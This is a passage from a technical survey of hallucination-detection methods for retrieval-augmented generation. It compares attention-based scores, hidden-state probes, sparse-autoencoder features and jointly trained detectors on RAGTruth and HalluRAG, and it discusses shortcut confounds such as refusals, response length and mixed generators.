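Yeh and colleagues also used six models to score responses from seven generators, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They report, in a chart without exact values, that a generator wasn't always the best detector of its own errors. Llama-2-7B did at least as well as Llama-3-8B on Llama-3-8B's own responses. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B gave stable results across generators, and two 2025 models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 4 Scout, also did well.

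Scoring one model's response with another model is useful for developers who can't see inside their generator, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. When Llama-2-7B scores GPT-4's response, the context score measures how the passage affects Llama-2-7B's own predictions. If this works about as well as having a model score its own responses, much of LUMINA's success may come from the relation between the passage and the response. ReDeEP may transfer less well. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a rerun of ReDeEP and suggests that the knowledge score from a 13B Llama model is less informative on text from other models.

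LUMINA needs two passes but was still faster than ReDeEP in Yeh and colleagues' tests. It took 0.54 to 0.88 seconds per response on one H100 GPU, while ReDeEP took 0.72 to 1.17 seconds. Yeh and colleagues attribute this partly to ReDeEP having to store the attention maps from every layer, which grow with the square of the text length.

### Semantic entropy in place of ReDeEP's scores

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's subtraction but bases both scores on *semantic entropy*, which measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. To compute it, a developer samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy of the groups. If eight of ten answers mean "Berlin" and two mean "Paris", the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats.

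Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so SEReDeEP uses a probe that estimates from a single hidden state whether semantic entropy is high. The new knowledge score is the change in this estimate across a feed-forward layer. The new context score is how many standard deviations the current token's estimate lies above the mean for the passage tokens that a head attends to. The method subtracts this score, so a token that is more uncertain than the passage counts as better grounded, even though high semantic entropy is normally a warning sign.

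Wang tested the method on Llama-3, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. The AUROCs on RAGTruth were:

| Scores used | Llama-3 | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, main comparison | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.761 |
| ReDeEP, ablation | 0.727 | 0.653 | 0.752 |
| New context score, old knowledge score | 0.765 | 0.743 | 0.745 |
| Old context score, new knowledge score | 0.744 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
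| Both new scores (SEReDeEP) | 0.782 | 0.703 | 0.784 |

In the main comparison, SEReDeEP matches ReDeEP on Llama-3 and gains 0.004 and 0.023 on the other two models. On HalluRAG, it gains between 0.001 and 0.025. The two sets of ReDeEP results differ by up to 0.056, which is larger than any of these gains. For Mistral-7B, replacing only the context score works better than replacing both scores. The source of the Llama-3 responses for HalluRAG is also unclear, since that dataset has none. SEReDeEP still needs separate choices of heads, layers and weights for each model and dataset, so it doesn't solve the tuning problem either.

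### False citations

FACTUM, which Dassen and colleagues released in January 2026, looks for citations of documents that don't support the claim. It scores one token, the number of the cited source. Attention to the first token, discussed earlier, is one of its four measures. The others are:

- *Contextual alignment* averages the last-layer hidden states of all the passage tokens, weighted by a head's attention, and takes the cosine similarity with the citation token. ReDeEP instead weights its selected tokens equally.
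- *Parametric force* is the length of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. It replaces ReDeEP's logit-lens comparison.
- *Pathway alignment* is the cosine similarity between the vectors that attention and the feed-forward layer add at the same layer.

If attention adds (3, 4) and the feed-forward layer adds (6, 8), the pathway alignment is 1. The alignment is 0 if the feed-forward layer adds (−8, 6) instead, and −1 if it adds (−6, −8). Parametric force is 10 in all three cases.

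Dassen and colleagues used reports on English translations of documents from the TREC NeuCLIR 2024 collection. Llama-3.2-3B produced 93 false citations, about 31% of its total, and Llama-3.1-8B produced 107, about 19%. A 70B Llama model labelled the citations. On 100 of these labels, its chance-corrected agreement with human assessors was 0.68, close to the 0.71 between the assessors.

The method condenses each measure into one feature and gives the features to a small classifier. With ten-fold validation split by report, the best AUROC from three types of classifier was:

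| Features | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP's two scores | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Contextual alignment and parametric force | 0.676 | 0.687 |
| All four FACTUM measures | 0.715 | 0.737 |
| Length-normalised entropy, no classifier | 0.637 | 0.671 |

FACTUM scores highest on both models, but with only about 100 false citations for each model, the 95% intervals are roughly ±0.06. The paper's headline improvement of 37.5% compares FACTUM's 0.737 with the 0.536 ReDeEP scored using logistic regression, its worst classifier for the 8B model. Length-normalised entropy, which needs no training, beats ReDeEP's scores on that model. FACTUM's precision on the 8B model was 0.334, so about two in three of the citations it flagged were correct.

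Parametric force was higher for correct citations in both models, but Sun and colleagues found a higher knowledge score on ungrounded responses. Dassen and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge can help a model confirm what it reads. However, the two measures aren't equivalent. The numbering of documents in a particular prompt isn't in the training data, so a large feed-forward update at the token for a document's number can't simply be recall of the right number.

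They also argue that the signs of a correct citation change with model size. In the 3B model, all four measures were higher for correct citations. In the 8B model, pathway alignment was higher for correct citations with two classifiers and lower with the third, and contextual alignment was similarly inconsistent. This is weak evidence for an effect of size, because the direction depends on the classifier and the comparison covers only two models.

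### Tracing fragments to their sources

Attention weights can be a poor guide to which parts of the passage influenced an answer. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This method starts from the model's score for a generated token and works backwards, dividing the score at each step among the inputs that produced it. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a value whose share of the score is 4, they receive 3 and 1. Repeating this through every layer shows how much each earlier token contributed to the score.

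The method divides the passage into sentences and the response into lines. To link a line to its sources, it averages the relevance over the line's content words, such as nouns, verbs and negations, then takes the highest value within each earlier sentence or line. The strongest links form a graph. In the researchers' examples, ungrounded lines depend more on the response so far and less on the passage.

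The final classifier reads the line together with the text of its linked sources but doesn't receive the link strengths, so the internal signal only determines which evidence it gets. The classifier is AlignScore, a model with 124 million parameters already trained to judge whether two texts agree, which Hu and colleagues fine-tuned. On 100 examples, adding fragments in order of relevance changed the generator's output faster than adding them at random, so the links identify influential text.

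On RAGTruth, the method had an F1 of 0.766 for Llama-2-7B and 0.818 for Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.735 and 0.759 for LRP4RAG, an earlier method based on relevance propagation. The data contain 989 responses per model, which matches the number of question-answering prompts. On questions from Dolly, the F1 was 0.822 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.897 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.817 and 0.808 for LRP4RAG. GPT-4 labelled the Dolly answers by comparing them with reference answers, not by checking them against the passage.

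The lead for Llama-2-13B may only reflect a difference in scoring. Hu and colleagues appear to count grounded responses as the positive class. The competing results must count ungrounded ones, because some of their combinations of precision and recall would otherwise be impossible. About 60% of the Llama-2-13B responses are grounded, so with grounded as the positive class, labelling every response grounded would give an F1 of 0.747.

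The comparison also lacks a fine-tuned AlignScore that reads either the whole passage or sentences chosen by ordinary text similarity. Without that control, the results don't show how much the generator's internals contribute. Linking each line to more fragments improved F1 up to 15 fragments, which suggests the checker benefits from seeing more of the text. Relevance propagation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a backward pass through the model for every generated token.

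## Training a probe on hidden states

A probe learns from labeled examples whatever pattern in the hidden states separates ungrounded text from grounded text. In Llama-2-7B, the hidden states are 4,096 numbers per token at every layer. ReDeEP, LUMINA and FACTUM instead compute scores based on their own assumptions about what ungrounded text should look like inside a model.

To train a probe, developers must choose which model's hidden states to read, which layer and tokens to read them from, how large a classifier to use, and what labels to train it on. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes SAPLMA, the earliest probe compared here, which is a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones. Ridder and Schilling used the same kind of network on HalluRAG. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*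 (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, which reads features computed from hidden states. In 2026, Ridder and colleagues trained a detector together with its generator and called the result RAGognizer, while Rathmayr and colleagues probed an observer model.

| Detector | Whose states | Layer | Tokens | Classifier | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | A model reading statements | Best of five | Last token | Small neural network | True or false |
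| HalluRAG classifiers | Generator | Middle or last | Last token of each sentence | Small neural network | Ungrounded or not, by sentence |
| RAGLens | Generator or another model | Usually near the middle | Highest value over the response | One curve per feature | Ungrounded or not, by response |
| RAGognizer | Generator, after fine-tuning | Middle | Every response token | Small neural network | Ungrounded or not, by token |
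| Observer probe | A separate model | Middle | Average over the response | Linear | Ungrounded or not, by response |

### Probes on the generator

The SAPLMA dataset contains 6,084 short statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, Azaria and Mitchell took true statements from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from another row. A language model processes each statement, and a network with three hidden layers uses the hidden state of the last token to classify the statement as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell always tested this classifier on a topic that was not in its training data. With the middle layer of Llama-2-7B, the average accuracy was 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. With OPT-6.7B, a model from 2022, the best layer reached 71%.

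These statements come without a passage, so the labels indicate whether a statement is true, not whether a passage supports it. The model didn't write them either. When Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7B write 245 statements, the classifier's best accuracy was only 64%. The AUROC for the same layer was 0.761, so part of the problem was the threshold. The classifier labeled about 70% of the statements true when only 49% were. Choosing a threshold on 30% of the statements raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

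Later work questions whether SAPLMA detects truth in general. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that SAPLMA was trained only on affirmative statements, and reports other researchers' conclusion that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in those data but not beyond them. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies the same type of classifier to transformed statements and argues that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

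The classifier also has about 1.1 million weights but was trained on only around 5,000 statements, so it could easily memorise them. Azaria and Mitchell tested for this by shuffling the labels. Training accuracy fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, which they take as evidence that the network can't completely overfit. But they trained for only five passes over the data, so the short training, rather than the network's size, may have prevented memorising.

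Ridder and Schilling trained their classifiers on the last token of each sentence, using HalluRAG's labels for whether the sentence was grounded. Besides hidden states, they tried the activations inside a feed-forward layer, before it adds its output to the residual stream. The average accuracies over ten training runs were:

| Input to the classifier | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, middle layer | 65.4% | 67.5% |
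| Hidden state, last layer | 60.4% | 73.3% |
| Feed-forward activations, middle layer | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| Feed-forward activations, last layer | 64.9% | 74.9% |

The test data are balanced, so random guessing would again score 50%. Combining several inputs didn't help much. The results vary with the numerical precision of the generator's weights. With weights compressed to four bits, all four inputs reached about 71% for Llama-2-7B. Four-bit Mistral-7B reached 78.9%, but Ridder and Schilling consider the Mistral test sets for individual precisions too small to analyse in detail. Separate classifiers for answerable and unanswerable prompts mostly scored higher, perhaps because refusals are easy to recognise.

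The accuracies are less certain than they look. Only about 10% of Mistral-7B's sentences are ungrounded, and the researchers balanced both the training and test sets by repeating examples, which adds no new information. The spread between training runs doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test sentences.

Ridder and Schilling got an accuracy of around 50% for Llama-2-13B. They describe the model's behaviour in their project as erratic and note that the result conflicts with other research. The model's hidden states probably do contain a usable signal, since Xiong and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.896 from them on RAGTruth.

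### An observer that reads the finished response

Once the observer has read a finished response, Rathmayr and colleagues average its hidden states over the $T$ response tokens at one middle layer:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

They leave out the passage and question tokens, which come before the response and so have the same states whatever it contains.

The probe is a logistic regression on a standardised and shortened version of this average:

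$$P(\text{ungrounded}) = \sigma\left(w \cdot W^{\top}\frac{\bar{h}-\mu}{s} + b\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each dimension in the training data. Without standardising, dimensions with small values would need larger weights to have the same effect, and training penalises large weights. The matrix $W$ projects the standardised values onto 512 principal components, the directions in which the training examples vary most. Training fits only the 512 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$.

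The steps before $\sigma$ are all linear, so a developer can merge them into one weight per dimension of the hidden state. The value that $\sigma$ turns into a probability is therefore the average of the response's per-token scores. In a long response, a short error can have too little effect on this average to be detected, as can also happen with LUMINA.

The researchers fitted the probe on RAGTruth's training responses with four observers from 2024. On the test responses, the AUROC was 0.879 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.888 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.894 for Qwen2.5-14B. The largest observer has more than four times as many parameters as the smallest, but its AUROC is only 0.015 higher. Summaries were the hardest task, with AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.838, compared with 0.858 to 0.880 for the other two tasks.

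A developer can change the generator without refitting the probe, but changing the observer requires a refit. The prompt template and numerical precision must also match those used to train the probe. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally mixed precisions during development, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16.

### Choosing tokens, a layer and a classifier size

To choose tokens and a layer, Rathmayr and colleagues ran five-fold validation on 5,000 training responses. The AUROCs are lower than on the test set and are only comparable with one another:

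| States used | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over response, middle layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Average over response, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last response token, best layer | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last prompt token, best layer | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

Averaging beat both single tokens for all 28 combinations of layer and observer, by at least 0.070. The researchers tested only those two tokens, so another could do better, including the last token, which SAPLMA and HalluRAG use.

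They expected the last prompt token to perform near chance because the observer has not yet processed any of the response at that point. But if the 5,000 responses cover all three RAGTruth tasks, the score should be higher. Business overviews are ungrounded more than twice as often as the other responses, so a probe that only identified the task from the prompt would have an AUROC of about 0.68. The low score suggests that the probe was poorly fitted at this position or that most of the sample came from one task, and either problem makes the single-token results harder to interpret.

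Using the final layer instead of the selected one lowered performance by 0.054 to 0.078. The selected layers lie at or just past the midpoint of each model, such as layer 15 from the end in the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B. The search covered only the upper half of the layers, and for Llama-3.1-8B it selected the lowest layer tested, so an even lower layer might work better. Xiong and colleagues also found that middle layers work best for summaries and question answering, while the choice of layer made little difference for business overviews. For Mistral-7B on HalluRAG, however, the last layer gave better results.

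The last layer is usually a worse place for a detector than a middle layer, probably because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. RAGognizer provides some evidence for this. With the detector at the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, the token-level AUROC was 0.927. When Ridder and colleagues removed the part that predicts the next token and trained the model only to detect, the score rose to 0.931. Moving the detector to the last layer then raised it to 0.937. These gains are small, but the last layer did better than the middle one when the model didn't have to predict text.

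The size of the classifier matters most when labels are scarce. Rathmayr and colleagues compared their probe with one that uses every dimension of the hidden state and the software's default penalty on large weights. The AUROCs on the RAGTruth test set were:

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions, default penalty | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
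| 512 components, default penalty | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.888 |

With all dimensions, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data, so it had nearly memorised that data. The gap between training and test scores was 0.087 to 0.202 across the four observers. With 512 components, the gap was only 0.009 to 0.013.

A stronger penalty works as well as the projection. When the researchers tuned the penalty on the training data, the probe with all dimensions reached an AUROC of 0.886 to 0.900, which is 0.006 to 0.010 higher than the 512-component version. They kept the projection because it needs no tuning, and they had decided beforehand to switch only for a gain above 0.015. They did choose the number of components using test scores, but this could inflate the results only slightly, since using 256 or 1,024 components changes AUROC by at most 0.007.

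### Generators missing from the training data

All six RAGTruth generators contributed to both the training and test data, so the headline AUROC doesn't show how well the probe would work on a generator it wasn't trained on. When Rathmayr and colleagues held out one generator at a time, the average effect was tiny. For individual generators, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.027 with the test passages left in the training data, and from −0.018 to +0.013 with them removed. The researchers conclude only that leaving out a generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

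That limit applies to generators similar to the ones in training. Three of the six are versions of Llama-2, so holding one out still leaves two similar models in the training set. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are also related. A stricter test would hold out a whole model family, and the most useful test would add responses from current models, because all six generators date from 2023.

The probe also performs less well on a single generator than the pooled results suggest. With Qwen2.5-14B as the observer, its AUROC was 0.811 on GPT-4's responses, 0.842 on Llama-2-7B's and 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's. The average over the six generators is 0.857, against 0.894 for the pooled responses. A probe can raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher scores to responses from generators that make more errors, even if it can't separate each generator's good responses from its bad ones. A developer with one generator can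 expect a score closer to the average.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A single dimension of a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The SAE that Xiong and colleagues use for Llama-2-7B turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which 192 are active for any token.

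RAGLens takes each feature's highest value over the response. It then ranks the features by *mutual information* with the label, which measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether the response is ungrounded. The top 1,000 enter a *generalised additive model*, which learns a separate curve $f_j$ for each feature and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{1000} f_j(\bar{z}_j)$$

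Here $P$ is the probability that the response is ungrounded and $\bar{z}_j$ is the highest value of feature $j$.

Taking the maximum suits features that fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 0.2% of tokens in ungrounded responses and 0.05% in grounded ones. In a 100-token response, it fires at least once in 18% of ungrounded cases and 5% of grounded ones, and the tokens where it doesn't fire don't lower the maximum. But longer responses also tend to have higher maximums. In a grounded response of 400 tokens, the same feature fires at least once 18% of the time, as often as in an ungrounded response of 100 tokens.

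Xiong and colleagues compared this with using only the last token. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, it raised the AUROC over the last-token baseline from 0.751 to 0.819 for summaries, from 0.810 to 0.884 for question answering, and from 0.830 to 0.845 for business overviews. These results support the finding that a probe should use the whole response.

Replacing the curves with a logistic regression on the same features lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05 on the three tasks. Neural networks and boosted decision trees, which can also learn interactions between features, performed worse than the curves. Rathmayr and colleagues did not try a non-linear classifier on their observers, so using one may improve their method somewhat.

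On RAGTruth, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.841 for Llama-2-7B's responses and 0.896 for Llama-2-13B's, compared with 0.746 and 0.824 for ReDeEP. But ReDeEP uses labels only to choose a few settings, while RAGLens uses them to fit 1,000 curves. The table of competing results also repeats the apparent copying error in Sun and colleagues' paper.

RAGLens scored 0.876 and 0.857 on Dolly (AC), but these results deserve more caution because two-fold validation on about 100 responses leaves around 50 for choosing 1,000 features. The method estimates mutual information by sorting each feature's values into 50 bins. If the values all differ, nearly every response gets its own bin, and every feature looks perfectly informative.

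The SAE itself may not improve detection. When Xiong and colleagues put Llama-2-7B's raw hidden states through the same selection and classifier, the hidden states performed about as well as the SAE features as long as many dimensions were kept. With few dimensions, the SAE features performed better, especially on two summarisation datasets. Sparsity also lowered accuracy. For Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on RAGTruth was 78.1% with the values before the SAE's activation function, which are not sparse, and 76.1% with the sparse values after it. On summaries of meetings, the accuracies were 68.7% and 56.4%.

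The SAE does offer an explanation that a person can inspect. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B fires on unsupported numbers and times, as when a response gives someone's age as 34 and the passage contains no age. GPT-5 wrote this description from 24 examples, then used it to predict how strongly the feature would fire on 24 new ones. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.67, so the description is useful but incomplete. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that some features remain generic or mix several concepts.

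### Whether a probe reads the text or the writing process

Earlier work has probed models on text they did not write, although Rathmayr and colleagues say they know of none. SAPLMA's main experiments used statements that the model only read, and in December 2025 Xiong and colleagues applied detectors fitted on one model's features to responses from other models.

An observer model's score reflects the text it reads, not how the generator wrote it. If the observer's hidden states predict the label, either the observer has compared the response with the passage or some feature of the wording correlates with errors.

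A probe on the generator may be doing much the same thing. The generator's hidden states are the same, apart from rounding, whether it is writing a response or processing the finished text after the same prompt. Unlike an observer's states, they also determined which token was likely to come next. If the generator gave "Berlin" and "Paris" similar probabilities, its state just before the word reflects that, while an observer might have given one of them nearly all the probability.

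Nobody has measured how much this extra information helps by using the same probe on both kinds of model. A rough comparison suggests it helps little. On Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth responses, RAGLens scored 0.841 using that model's own states, while the observer probe on Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.842. For Llama-2-13B, the scores were 0.896 and 0.916. However, the classifiers differ, and Qwen2.5-14B is newer and generally stronger, which could make up for the missing information.

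A probe that detects unsupported text from a generator's hidden states might only be responding to a mismatch between the text and the retrieved sources that any capable reader would notice. A different model's hidden states can support a similar prediction, so the probe's success does not establish that the generator "knew" its text was unsupported as it wrote.

Edits to the passage offer more direct evidence that a probe's features reflect this mismatch. In one of Xiong and colleagues' cases, an article reports that a medal's eligibility has been renewed from 1 January without giving the year, and the response adds "2021". A feature for unsupported numbers activates on the date. The feature's value dropped when the researchers added 2021 to the article without changing the response, but stayed high when they added 2023 instead. They got similar results with one example from each of the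 other two RAGTruth tasks. These three chosen cases show that the feature can respond to the passage and not just to the wording of the response, but they can't show how reliable it is.

Some features may also affect what the generator writes. The unsupported-number feature in Llama-3.1-8B described earlier often fires just before the number, on the last word of "at the age of". When the feature was set to zero, the model continued with "25", and when it was forced to a high value, the model continued with "an unspecified age". In this example, the feature seems to be a warning signal that affects the model's output, rather than the cause of the error. Other features fire only after the model has written the error.

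If the observer confuses the two date ranges in the ultrasound passage, as the generator did, its hidden states may contain no sign of the error. Using an observer from a different model family might reduce such shared mistakes, but Rathmayr and colleagues did not test how often they occur.

### Training the generator with its detector

RAGognizer changes the hidden states to make errors easier to detect. Ridder and colleagues attach a small neural network, the *detection head*, to the generator's middle layer. They also add *LoRA adapters*, small trainable matrices that adjust the model while its original weights stay fixed. Training minimises two losses together:

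$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detection}}$$

The first measures how well the model predicts the response, and the second measures how well the head labels each response token. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. When the head makes a mistake, training adjusts both the head and the adapters in the layers below it.

For Llama-2-7B, the AUROC for separating ungrounded from grounded tokens at the middle layer rose from 0.789 to 0.896 on RAGognize. Fine-tuning on reference answers without a detection loss did not improve it. The joint training also changed what the model wrote:

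| Share of responses on RAGognize | Llama-2-7B, original | Joint training | Reference answers only | Qwen3-4B, original | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded, all prompts | 57.0% | 13.3% | 43.8% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Ungrounded, answerable prompts | 43.0% | 15.5% | 60.9% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Ungrounded, unanswerable prompts | 70.9% | 11.1% | 26.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Declined to answer | 23.0% | 45.2% | 66.6% | 45.2% | 46.8% |

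Half of the prompts are unanswerable, so an ideal model would decline 50% of them. Much of Llama-2-7B's improvement comes from learning when to decline. Qwen3-4B already did this well before joint training, which reduced its ungrounded responses by only two percentage points. Developers using a recent model should expect a reduction closer to Qwen3-4B's.

The comparison with reference answers doesn't isolate the effect of the detection loss, because the two models learn from different text. The joint model must train on responses that contain some ungrounded tokens to learn from token labels, whereas the other model trains on reference answers. A better control would train on the same responses with $\lambda$ set to zero. The ungrounded rate for the second model also seems to include refusals. That model declined two thirds of all prompts, many of them answerable, and its rate of 60.9% on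 answerable prompts would be hard to reach otherwise.

RAGognizer scores each token as the model writes it, and its detection head adds only 3.7 million parameters. But it requires fine-tuning the generator, which rules out most closed models, and Ridder and colleagues did not check whether the training harmed performance on unrelated benchmarks. The head can also work as a probe on text that other models wrote. On RAGTruth's question-answering responses, the version built on Qwen3-4B had a token-level AUROC of 0.903.

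### Labels for truth and labels for support

A probe trained on whether answers are true learns to detect something different from one trained on whether the retrieved passages support them. Rathmayr and colleagues fitted probes on up to 428,619 question-answering examples without passages, labelled by how closely each answer overlapped with a reference answer. On RAGTruth, these probes had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.723, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for probes fitted on 15,090 RAGTruth responses. The two sets of probes also differed in layer, numerical precision and number of dimensions. Using full-dimensional RAGTruth probes for the comparison removes the difference in dimensions and narrows the gap to between 0.080 and 0.208, but the much larger training set still did not make up for using labels that record truth instead of support.

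Tests where the passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge show the difference more directly. Ridder and colleagues compared RAGognizer with HallucinationProbes, a linear token-level probe that Obeso and colleagues released in 2025. Obeso and colleagues' probe reads Llama-3.1-8B, also with LoRA adapters, and its training treats the model's stored knowledge as the main reference. The test questions come from ConflictQA and concern popular Wikipedia subjects, which the researchers assume the models know about. The response-level AUROCs were:

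| Passage | RAGognizer | HallucinationProbes |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | 0.961 | 0.974 |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | 0.938 | 0.851 |
| None | 0.693 | 0.723 |

When the passage contradicts what the model has stored, RAGognizer's score drops by 0.023 and HallucinationProbes' score drops by 0.122. The two use different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but this is the pattern to expect if RAGognizer's probe detects whether the passage supports the output and HallucinationProbes' probe detects whether the output is true. The distinction matters in ordinary use because people often add retrieval so that a model can answer from documents newer than its training data.

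## Checking that the detector has not learned a shortcut

A detector can achieve a high AUROC on a test set without measuring whether the retrieved text supports the response, if something easier to detect correlates with the labels. In HalluRAG, refusals to answer are one such cue. In RAGTruth, response length and the model that wrote the response both help predict the label.

### Refusals

Ridder and Schilling also trained and tested their HalluRAG classifiers separately on answerable and unanswerable prompts. The ranges below cover the four inputs they tried, at all numerical precisions together:

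| Prompts used | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.4–66.0% | 67.5–74.9% |
| Answerable only | 75.2–78.2% | 68.6–70.7% |
| Unanswerable only | 82.0–87.1% | 99.6–100% |

Ridder and Schilling point out that on an unanswerable prompt, the classifier mainly has to tell a refusal from an answer. A search for phrases such as "I cannot provide an answer" might do nearly as well without access to the model. The near-perfect result for Mistral-7B is therefore no evidence that unsupported claims can be detected from its hidden states.

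Ridder and Schilling infer from the improvement that the models encode ungrounded text differently for the two kinds of prompt. Their labelling rules suggest a simpler explanation, because the label of a refusal that states no facts depends on the prompt:

| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable prompt** | Often grounded | Ungrounded |
| **Unanswerable prompt** | Ungrounded | Grounded |

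A classifier for one kind of prompt can rely on whether the model declined, but a classifier for both kinds must also identify which kind each prompt is.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained the classifier on Llama-2-7B's middle-layer hidden states from only one kind of prompt, answerable or unanswerable, and tested it on both. Trained only on unanswerable prompts, it was 64.6% accurate, almost the same as the 65.4% with all prompts. Trained only on answerable prompts, it was 48.4% accurate, no better than guessing. Half the test prompts are answerable, so if the classifier trained on unanswerable prompts gets about 83% of the unanswerable ones right, as in the separate test, it must get only about 46% of the answerable ones right.

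A developer should therefore report results on answerable prompts separately, and leave out refusals when testing whether a detector can check claims.

### Response length

Longer responses have more room for errors, so a detector can improve its score by tracking length. It may then fail when a developer changes the prompt to ask for shorter answers. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) include the number of tokens as a baseline alongside 46 measures of uncertainty, to check whether those measures add any information beyond length. Counting tokens takes almost no computation, so other evaluations can easily include this baseline.

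Rathmayr and colleagues found that response length alone has an AUROC of 0.664 on the RAGTruth test set with all six generators. The AUROC is 0.712 on question answering but only 0.515 on summaries and 0.482 on business overviews, so part of the 0.664 must come from differences between the tasks. For example, summaries are the shortest responses and contain errors less often than business overviews do.

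To test whether the observer probe relied on response length, ungrounded responses were compared only with grounded responses from the same tenth of the length distribution. The AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the probe's overall ranking. The drop could be larger for question answering, where length is most informative, so repeating the control within each task would make it more convincing.

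*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides responses into quarters by length and reports the AUROC and base rate for each. The AUROC of its detector, the Latent Critic, stays between 0.955 and 0.980 across the quarters, while the base rate varies from 0.447 to 0.697. For the longest tenth of responses, the AUROC is 0.865 ± 0.080, based on 31 responses. The longest quarter runs from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still help the detector within it. Narrower bands would give a stricter test but leave fewer responses in each.

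Length can also affect the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) studies questions that models answered without a passage. Researchers often label such answers with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference, and treat a score below 0.3 as a hallucination. Suppose the reference is "Berlin" and the model writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin". One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and

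$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{6} + 1} = 0.286$$

If a correct answer is labeled a hallucination because it is a full sentence, a detector that gives long answers high hallucination scores would appear to work.

The choice of labels made a large difference in that study. On Mistral-7B's answers to Natural Questions, perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it, had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels but 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The same problem affects the question-answering examples that Rathmayr and colleagues used to train probes without passages, because their labels depend on word overlap with a reference answer. It does not affect RAGTruth, which has human labels.

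A detector that scores parts of a response needs a similar control for position, since the lookback ratio changes as the response grows.

### Mixed generators and tasks

RAGTruth's test set has 943 ungrounded and 1,757 grounded responses, so a pooled AUROC depends on about 1.66 million pairs. In 86% of these pairs, the two responses come from different generators, so a detector can improve its score by recognising which generator makes more errors.

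A detector that scored each response only by its generator's error rate on the test set would have an AUROC of 0.72 there. Using the task's error rate instead would give 0.73. Neither detector would check any claims. The first would have an AUROC of 0.5 on responses from a single generator, and the second would have an AUROC of 0.5 on responses from a single task.

Results from Rathmayr and colleagues show how pooling affects LettuceDetect, the observer probe and the two combined:

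| Detector | All responses pooled | Average over six generators | Average over three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.826 | 0.833 |
| Observer probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| Combined | 0.924 | 0.896 | 0.901 |

Pooling the tasks adds 0.02 to 0.04 to the AUROC in each case, but it matters more for a weak detector. MiniCheck, a text model that judges whether a passage supports a claim, has a pooled AUROC of 0.663 in the same tests, which is higher than its AUROC on any individual task (0.490 to 0.605).

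Even the AUROCs averaged over generators somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because each generator's 450 responses still mix three tasks. Splitting them by task would leave too few errors from the best models for a reliable estimate. A better option is to count only pairs of grounded and ungrounded responses that share a generator and task, then combine the counts into one AUROC. This uses all the data without rewarding the detector for recognising the generator or the task.

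### When support and use differ

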